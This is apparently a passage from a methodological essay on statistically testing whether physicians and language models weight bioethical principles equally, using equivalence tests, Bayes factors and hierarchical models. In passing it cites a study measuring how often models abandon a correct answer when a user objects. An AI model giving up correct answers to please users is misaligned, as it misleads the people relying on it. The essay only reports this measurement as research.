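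In another part of the survey, the doctors read about a patient whose condition worsened during an expensive treatment. They listed and ranked their own criteria for continuing it. The patient's will almost always ranked first, so asking for a ranking revealed a priority that had not appeared in the ratings.

The priorities people state can also change quickly. Altamirano-Bustamante and colleagues (2013), in *Promoting networks between evidence-based medicine and values-based medicine in continuing medical education*, surveyed Mexican healthcare workers before and after an online ethics course. The 973 who completed it ranked autonomy tenth among their values before the course and third afterwards. They may have come to value autonomy more, or learned that they were expected to say so. The study had no comparison group, and about two-thirds of those who registered did not finish.

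### What language models say they value

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and notes that people's stated preferences often reflect ideals or socially desirable answers.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 social settings. The models then chose between an action that expressed each value and one that went against it. Their stated position and chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of comparisons. If the models had favored the value in three-quarters of their answers to each task, and the two sets of answers were unrelated, we would expect about 38% to conflict.

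The paper's main measure makes the gap between models' statements and actions look much larger than a simple match rate does. This measure, the "alignment rate", is an F1 score, which here ignores every case in which a model agreed with a value and acted on it. GPT-3.5-turbo scored only 0.18, although its statements matched its actions about 81% of the time. The experiment also considers one value at a time, so it can't show which value a model would put first when values conflict.

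Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring priorities in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models which value should take priority in every pair of the 16 values in AIRiskDilemmas, and ranked the values by how often each won. They compared this stated ranking with one based on the models' choices in the 3,000 dilemmas, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

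The correlation depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a value in every stated comparison, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "it depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. It also rose for many other models. But when the models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made so few definite choices.

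Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 16 ranked values. We calculate rough 95% intervals of −0.3 to 0.6 for the first Llama result and 0.3 to 0.9 for the second. The improvement across many models is therefore better evidence than the change in any single model.

The neutral answers may be the most interesting part of the data for testing equal weights. When a neutral option was available, between 48% and 100% of a model's stated comparisons were neutral. A model that answers "equal" is directly claiming uniform priorities, while "it depends" suggests weights that change with the case. Excluding both answers makes sense for building a ranking, but the correlation of 0.7 then describes only the comparisons in which the model chose one principle over the other.

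If a model weights the principles nearly equally, both rankings will depend largely on incidental details of wording, so a low correlation between them doesn't necessarily mean that the model misreports its priorities.

A high correlation does not prove self-knowledge either. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated slightly better, at 0.35.

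Privacy ranked near the top for every leading model that Chiu and colleagues tested, so a generic ranking that put privacy there would partly match all of them. A study of stated priorities therefore needs to check whether a model's ranking predicts its own choices better than another model's ranking does.

Some apparent gaps between judgement and decision are consistent positions, because someone can blame a patient for smoking and still believe that justice requires allocating a kidney by lottery. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) presented models with two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their health through drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, against 4.42 from people in an earlier study. Most of those people gave the kidney to the other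 patient, but the models usually chose to allocate it at random, and their answers described allocation based on past behaviour as unfair.

### Combining statements with choices

A decision-maker's claim to weight principles equally is weak evidence that they do so in practice. A doctor may call all four principles equally important because she has been taught that none outranks the others. A model's explanation can also seem balanced. In VALUEPRISM, Chandak and colleagues found that the models' replies mentioned an average of 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally, even though their recommendations hardly varied.

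Stated rankings can still make a test of choices more powerful. If each physician names her most important principle before seeing any cases, the researcher can use the narrower test with 1 degree of freedom. In the 48-case design, if a physician truly sides with autonomy in 75% of its conflicts and names it beforehand, the chance of a significant result rises from about 54% to 71%. If she names the wrong principle, the narrower test could easily miss her preference, so the researcher should still report the general test.

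Stated rankings can also help when tags are disputed, because they don't depend on how anyone labelled the cases. If a physician says she puts autonomy first, and her choices show the same priority under several reasonable labellings, a tagging error is less likely to explain the result. If her statements and choices disagree, the researcher can ask her about the cases where they conflict. She may have changed her priorities for those patients, or she may have thought the option tagged as violating autonomy was the one that respected it.

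## What would count as evidence for equal weights

A physician may say that she weights the principles equally, and the likelihood-ratio test may fail to reject equal weights for her, but neither shows that her weights are equal. *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues) gives an extreme example in which two young people and two older people rate how trustworthy someone is. The difference between the two groups is exactly zero, but four people are too few to show that age makes no difference.

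A study can support equal weights by showing that any difference between the weights is too small to matter, or that the answers fit equal weights better than a stated alternative. It cannot prove that the weights are exactly equal, however many answers it collects, because a small enough difference always remains possible.

### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that a meaningful difference exists and needs data to reject it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure:

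1. Before seeing the answers, choose the largest difference that would count as negligible in either direction. These are the equivalence bounds.
2. Estimate the difference and calculate its 90% confidence interval.
3. Conclude that the weights are practically equal only if the whole interval lies inside the bounds.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% threshold. One tests whether the difference is above the lower bound, and the other tests whether it is below the upper bound.

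Lakens applies the method to a replication of a study in which exposure to organic food had made people's moral judgements harsher. The replication had 184 participants, and its two groups differed by only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The bounds were 0.384 points in either direction, and the test rejected differences that large (p = 0.004).

A physician's answers give only an imprecise estimate of how often autonomy wins. If it wins 12 of its 24 conflicts in the 48-case design, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 31% to 69%. Narrowing that interval to between 45% and 55% would require an even split in about 384 conflicts involving autonomy, or about 770 cases in all. A 90% interval of the same width would require about 270 conflicts.

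Those figures assume a perfectly even split, which even a decision-maker with equal weights would rarely produce. To have an 80% chance of passing the test when the weights really are equal, we adapt Lakens's formula for sample size:

conflicts needed = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / (distance from 50% to the bound)²

The table also shows how long the cases would take at the pace of the VALUEPRISM survey, in which 50 cases took about an hour.

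| Win rates that count as equal | Conflicts involving autonomy | Total cases | Physician's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | about 860 | about 1,710 | 34 hours |
| 40% to 60% | about 215 | about 430 | 9 hours |
| 35% to 65% | about 95 | about 190 | 4 hours |
| 30% to 70% | about 54 | about 107 | 2 hours |

The choice of bounds is the weak point of the method. When theory and practice suggest no bounds, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. For a physician with 24 conflicts, that would mean bounds of about 20% and 80%, and a researcher could then classify someone who sides with autonomy three times in four as practically neutral. Dienes (2014) argues in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* that the bounds must come from the scientific context, not from the data or a generic default. For medical advice, a researcher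 could ask patients or ethicists how many recommendations in 100 close cases would have to change before they cared.

An even win rate for autonomy also doesn't show that all four weights are equal. A doctor could side with autonomy in all eight conflicts with justice, four of the eight with beneficence and none of the eight with nonmaleficence, and autonomy would still win 12 of 24. To support equality among all four weights, the researcher has to show that all six differences between pairs of weights lie inside the bounds. With bounds equivalent to a 40% to 60% win rate, we estimate that the researcher would need about 950 cases to have an 80% chance of showing this.

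A decision-maker can fail a test of equality and still pass an equivalence test, which checks only whether any difference falls within set bounds. In the earlier example with 1,680 cases, autonomy won 55% of its conflicts, and the likelihood-ratio test rejected equal weights. But the 90% interval for autonomy's win rate runs from about 52% to 58%, within bounds of 40% and 60%, so its advantage is real but negligible by that standard.

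### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. To calculate one, the researcher first states how likely each possible win rate would be if the weights were unequal. She then calculates the probability of the observed answers under equal weights and their average probability under unequal weights. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two probabilities. By a convention that Dienes describes, a ratio above 3 in favor of either hypothesis is substantial evidence for it, and a smaller ratio is weak evidence.

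Unlike a p-value, this method can distinguish evidence for equal weights from a lack of evidence. But its conclusion depends on which alternative win rates are considered. The table gives our calculations for two results from the 48-case design. Each row assumes that if autonomy's weight differs from the shared weight of the other three principles, all win rates in the stated range are equally likely.

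| Win rates expected under unequal weights | Autonomy wins 12 of 24: ratio in favour of equal weights | Autonomy wins 18 of 24: ratio in favour of unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% to 70% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 40% to 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An even split is substantial evidence for equal weights only in the first row. That row includes extreme win rates, such as 5% and 95%, which would almost never produce 12 wins out of 24. They lower the average probability of an even split to 4%, compared with 16% under equal weights. The last row includes only win rates modestly above or below 50%, which often produce even splits too.

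The alternatives also determine how much data the researcher needs. An even split in 14 conflicts gives a ratio above 3 with the widest range, but reaching that ratio with the narrowest range takes about 350 conflicts. A researcher who wants to support equal weights could therefore do so with little data by comparing them with implausibly extreme preferences.

The ratios for 18 wins also hold only if the researcher singled out autonomy in advance. If each of the four principles was equally likely to be the exception, we have to average over all four, and the ratio in the first row falls from 5.0 to 1.5.

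Dienes also warns that identical averages can be weak evidence of no effect. In his example, a theory predicts that a bad mood will reduce scores on a learning task by up to 20 percentage points. If the two groups have the same average score and the standard error is 10 points, the Bayes factor is 0.60, which favours no effect by a ratio of less than 2.

Some statisticians have recommended Bayes factors because equivalence tests rarely detect equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated a simulation study that supported this recommendation, but set every method to have the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence. Bayes factors and the best equivalence test had almost identical chances of detecting equivalence under this condition. The Bayes factor threshold needed to keep false claims to 5% ranged from 4.0 to 196.2, depending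 on the sample size, the equivalence bounds and the assumed alternatives.

In the 48-case design, with the widest range of alternatives, a result of 11, 12 or 13 wins meets the usual threshold of 3 for substantial evidence of equal weights. A doctor with equal weights gets such a result about 46% of the time, but a doctor who truly sides with autonomy in 60% of conflicts also gets one about 30% of the time. That 30% is a high error rate if a 60% win rate matters.

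### Estimating everyone together

In the hierarchical model that Chandak and colleagues fitted, a physician's weight for a principle is the average for physicians plus a personal deviation:

physician's weight = group mean + personal deviation

The model also estimates how large these deviations usually are, and it treats language models as a separate group with their own averages.

The physicians' group mean leans towards autonomy more strongly than the profile from their pooled votes.

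| Physicians' profile | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean from the hierarchical model | 55.8% | 26.2% | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Fitted to the pooled votes | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |

We calculate that the weight gap between autonomy and justice rises from 0.32 to 0.63. Pooling votes probably explains part of the difference, because it hides strong individual preferences. Suppose half the physicians have log-odds of +3 for choosing option 1 and half have −1. Their average log-odds are +1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing option 1. But only 61% of their votes go to option 1, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.45.

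The hierarchical group mean is also further from equal weights than the pooled profile is. We calculate that its Jensen–Shannon divergence from a profile with four equal shares is 0.110, compared with 0.043 for the pooled profile. The likelihood-ratio test did not reject equal weights for Ernie 4.5 VL, but in this analysis the model has an 88% probability of lying outside the physicians' range.

For an individual, the model combines her own answers with the group mean. A simplified formula shows how:

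share given to her own estimate = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

Suppose a physician's 50 answers give autonomy and justice exactly the same fitted weight, so her estimated difference is 0, with a standard error of 0.25. Suppose also that the spread, the standard deviation of physicians' true weight differences, is 0.25. Because the standard error equals the spread, the model gives her answers and the group mean equal influence. Its estimate of her difference is halfway between 0 and the group mean of 0.63, or about 0.32, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.66.

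If a physician's own test was inconclusive and we know little else about her except that she resembles the others on the panel, our best guess should be that she leans somewhat towards autonomy, as they do on average. Equal weights are a natural null hypothesis, but no evidence suggests that they are typical of physicians.

That default is reliable only if the model's assumptions hold. The group has to be relevant to the physician, and this panel was only a convenience sample. The model also assumes that individual deviations follow a normal distribution around one average. If physicians instead form distinct groups, as the British intensive-care doctors seemed to, the model could shift its estimate for a member of a small balanced group towards priorities she doesn't share.

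The adjustments for each case are also limited, because Chandak and colleagues constrained them to be unrelated to the value differences so that they could not absorb the effects of the principles. If a frightening prognosis tends to appear in cases where autonomy favours treatment, its influence can still inflate the weight for autonomy, both for individuals and for the group.

A normal distribution also gives zero probability to any exact value, so this model assumes that nobody's weights are exactly equal. Haaf and Rouder (2018), in *Some do and some don't?*, discuss the same problem in psychology experiments, where researchers want to know if some people show no effect. They also warn against testing people one by one and sorting them into those with and without an effect. Random error would make people with similar effects look different, so the split between 11 rejections and 14 non-rejections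 could exaggerate how much the physicians differ.

Their alternative is a "spike-and-slab" model, in which each person has some probability of having exactly no effect (the spike) and otherwise has an effect drawn from a range of values (the slab). They compare it with models in which everyone or nobody has an effect. In a version for VALUEPRISM, the spike would contain physicians who weight all four principles equally. The model would estimate how common such physicians are, but with 50 answers each, they would be hard to distinguish from physicians whose weights differ slightly. The comparison would also depend on the assumed width of the slab, since Bayes factors depend on the priors.

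### What better studies would cost

The most direct way to learn whether one particular physician has equal weights is to give her more distinct cases. At 1.2 minutes per case, the 770 cases in the earlier calculation would take her about 15 hours. Reviewers kept only 50 of 110 drafts for VALUEPRISM, so at that rate they would have to review about 1,700 drafts to produce 770 cases. Answering time hardly matters for language models. One answer to each of 500 cases would take as many queries as ten answers to each of 50 and would provide far more information about the weights, but someone would have to write and check the extra 450 cases.

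Choosing cases that separate the principles more sharply can save most of the physician's time. The next table shows how many cases are needed to estimate the difference between autonomy's weight and that of the other three principles to within about 0.2, assuming those three have equal weights and the answers split evenly. In a conflict of +1 against −1, a difference of 0.2 means the principle with more weight wins 55% of the time.

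| Cases in the study | Number needed | Physician's time |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs of principles, differences of +1 and −1 | about 770 | 15 hours |
| Only conflicts involving autonomy, differences of +1 and −1 | about 384 | 8 hours |
| Only conflicts involving autonomy, differences of +2 and −2 | about 96 | 2 hours |

The shortest design doesn't show how the physician ranks the other three principles against each other. It also requires dilemmas in which each option promotes one principle and violates the other, and physicians may weigh principles differently in such stark cases. A wrong tag would also distort the results more, because there would be fewer cases to offset it.

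Someone who tosses a coin would pass an equivalence test on these cases as easily as someone who carefully balances the principles. The study therefore also needs cases in which equal weights clearly favour one option, such as three principles against one. If each principle has a weight of 0.5 and the options differ by 1 on each, the physician should choose the favoured option about 73% of the time. About 35 such cases would usually be enough to distinguish her from a coin-tosser, and they would add about 40 minutes.

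Recruiting more respondents mainly helps answer questions about physicians as a group. Chandak and colleagues say that asking each physician for an unpaid hour limited the size of their panel. If we again assume that the spread and the standard error are both 0.25, we can estimate the average difference between two weights to within about 0.14 with the 25 physicians, and to within 0.07 with 100. As with pooled votes, an average difference near zero could hide opposite preferences among individual physicians.

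More respondents can also improve the estimates for individuals, but only through a hierarchical model. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They estimated each person's moral weights from eight choices and predicted the next five. As the number of people rose from 4 to 128, the hierarchical model's predictions improved, but the predictions of a model that treated each person separately did not.

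Under the same assumptions, we can estimate the difference between two of a physician's weights to within about 0.49 from her own 50 answers. Knowing the group's average and spread perfectly would reduce that margin only to about 0.35. Reducing it further would require her to answer more cases.

Kim and colleagues also found that people took longer over dilemmas in which the model predicted a nearly even choice. They suggest using response times to learn people's weights from fewer answers. Recording these times would take physicians no extra time, but physicians can also answer slowly because a case is long or clinically complicated.

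If every physician answers the same 50 cases, recruiting more physicians does not reduce the influence of those particular cases. A study could instead build a bank of several hundred cases and give each physician a different selection of 50, with some overlap to measure disagreement between physicians. Each physician would still spend an hour, and a hierarchical model could combine the answers. The group estimates would then depend less on any single dilemma. Researchers could also ask a few willing physicians to continue until the estimated gaps between their own weights were precise enough for an equivalence test.
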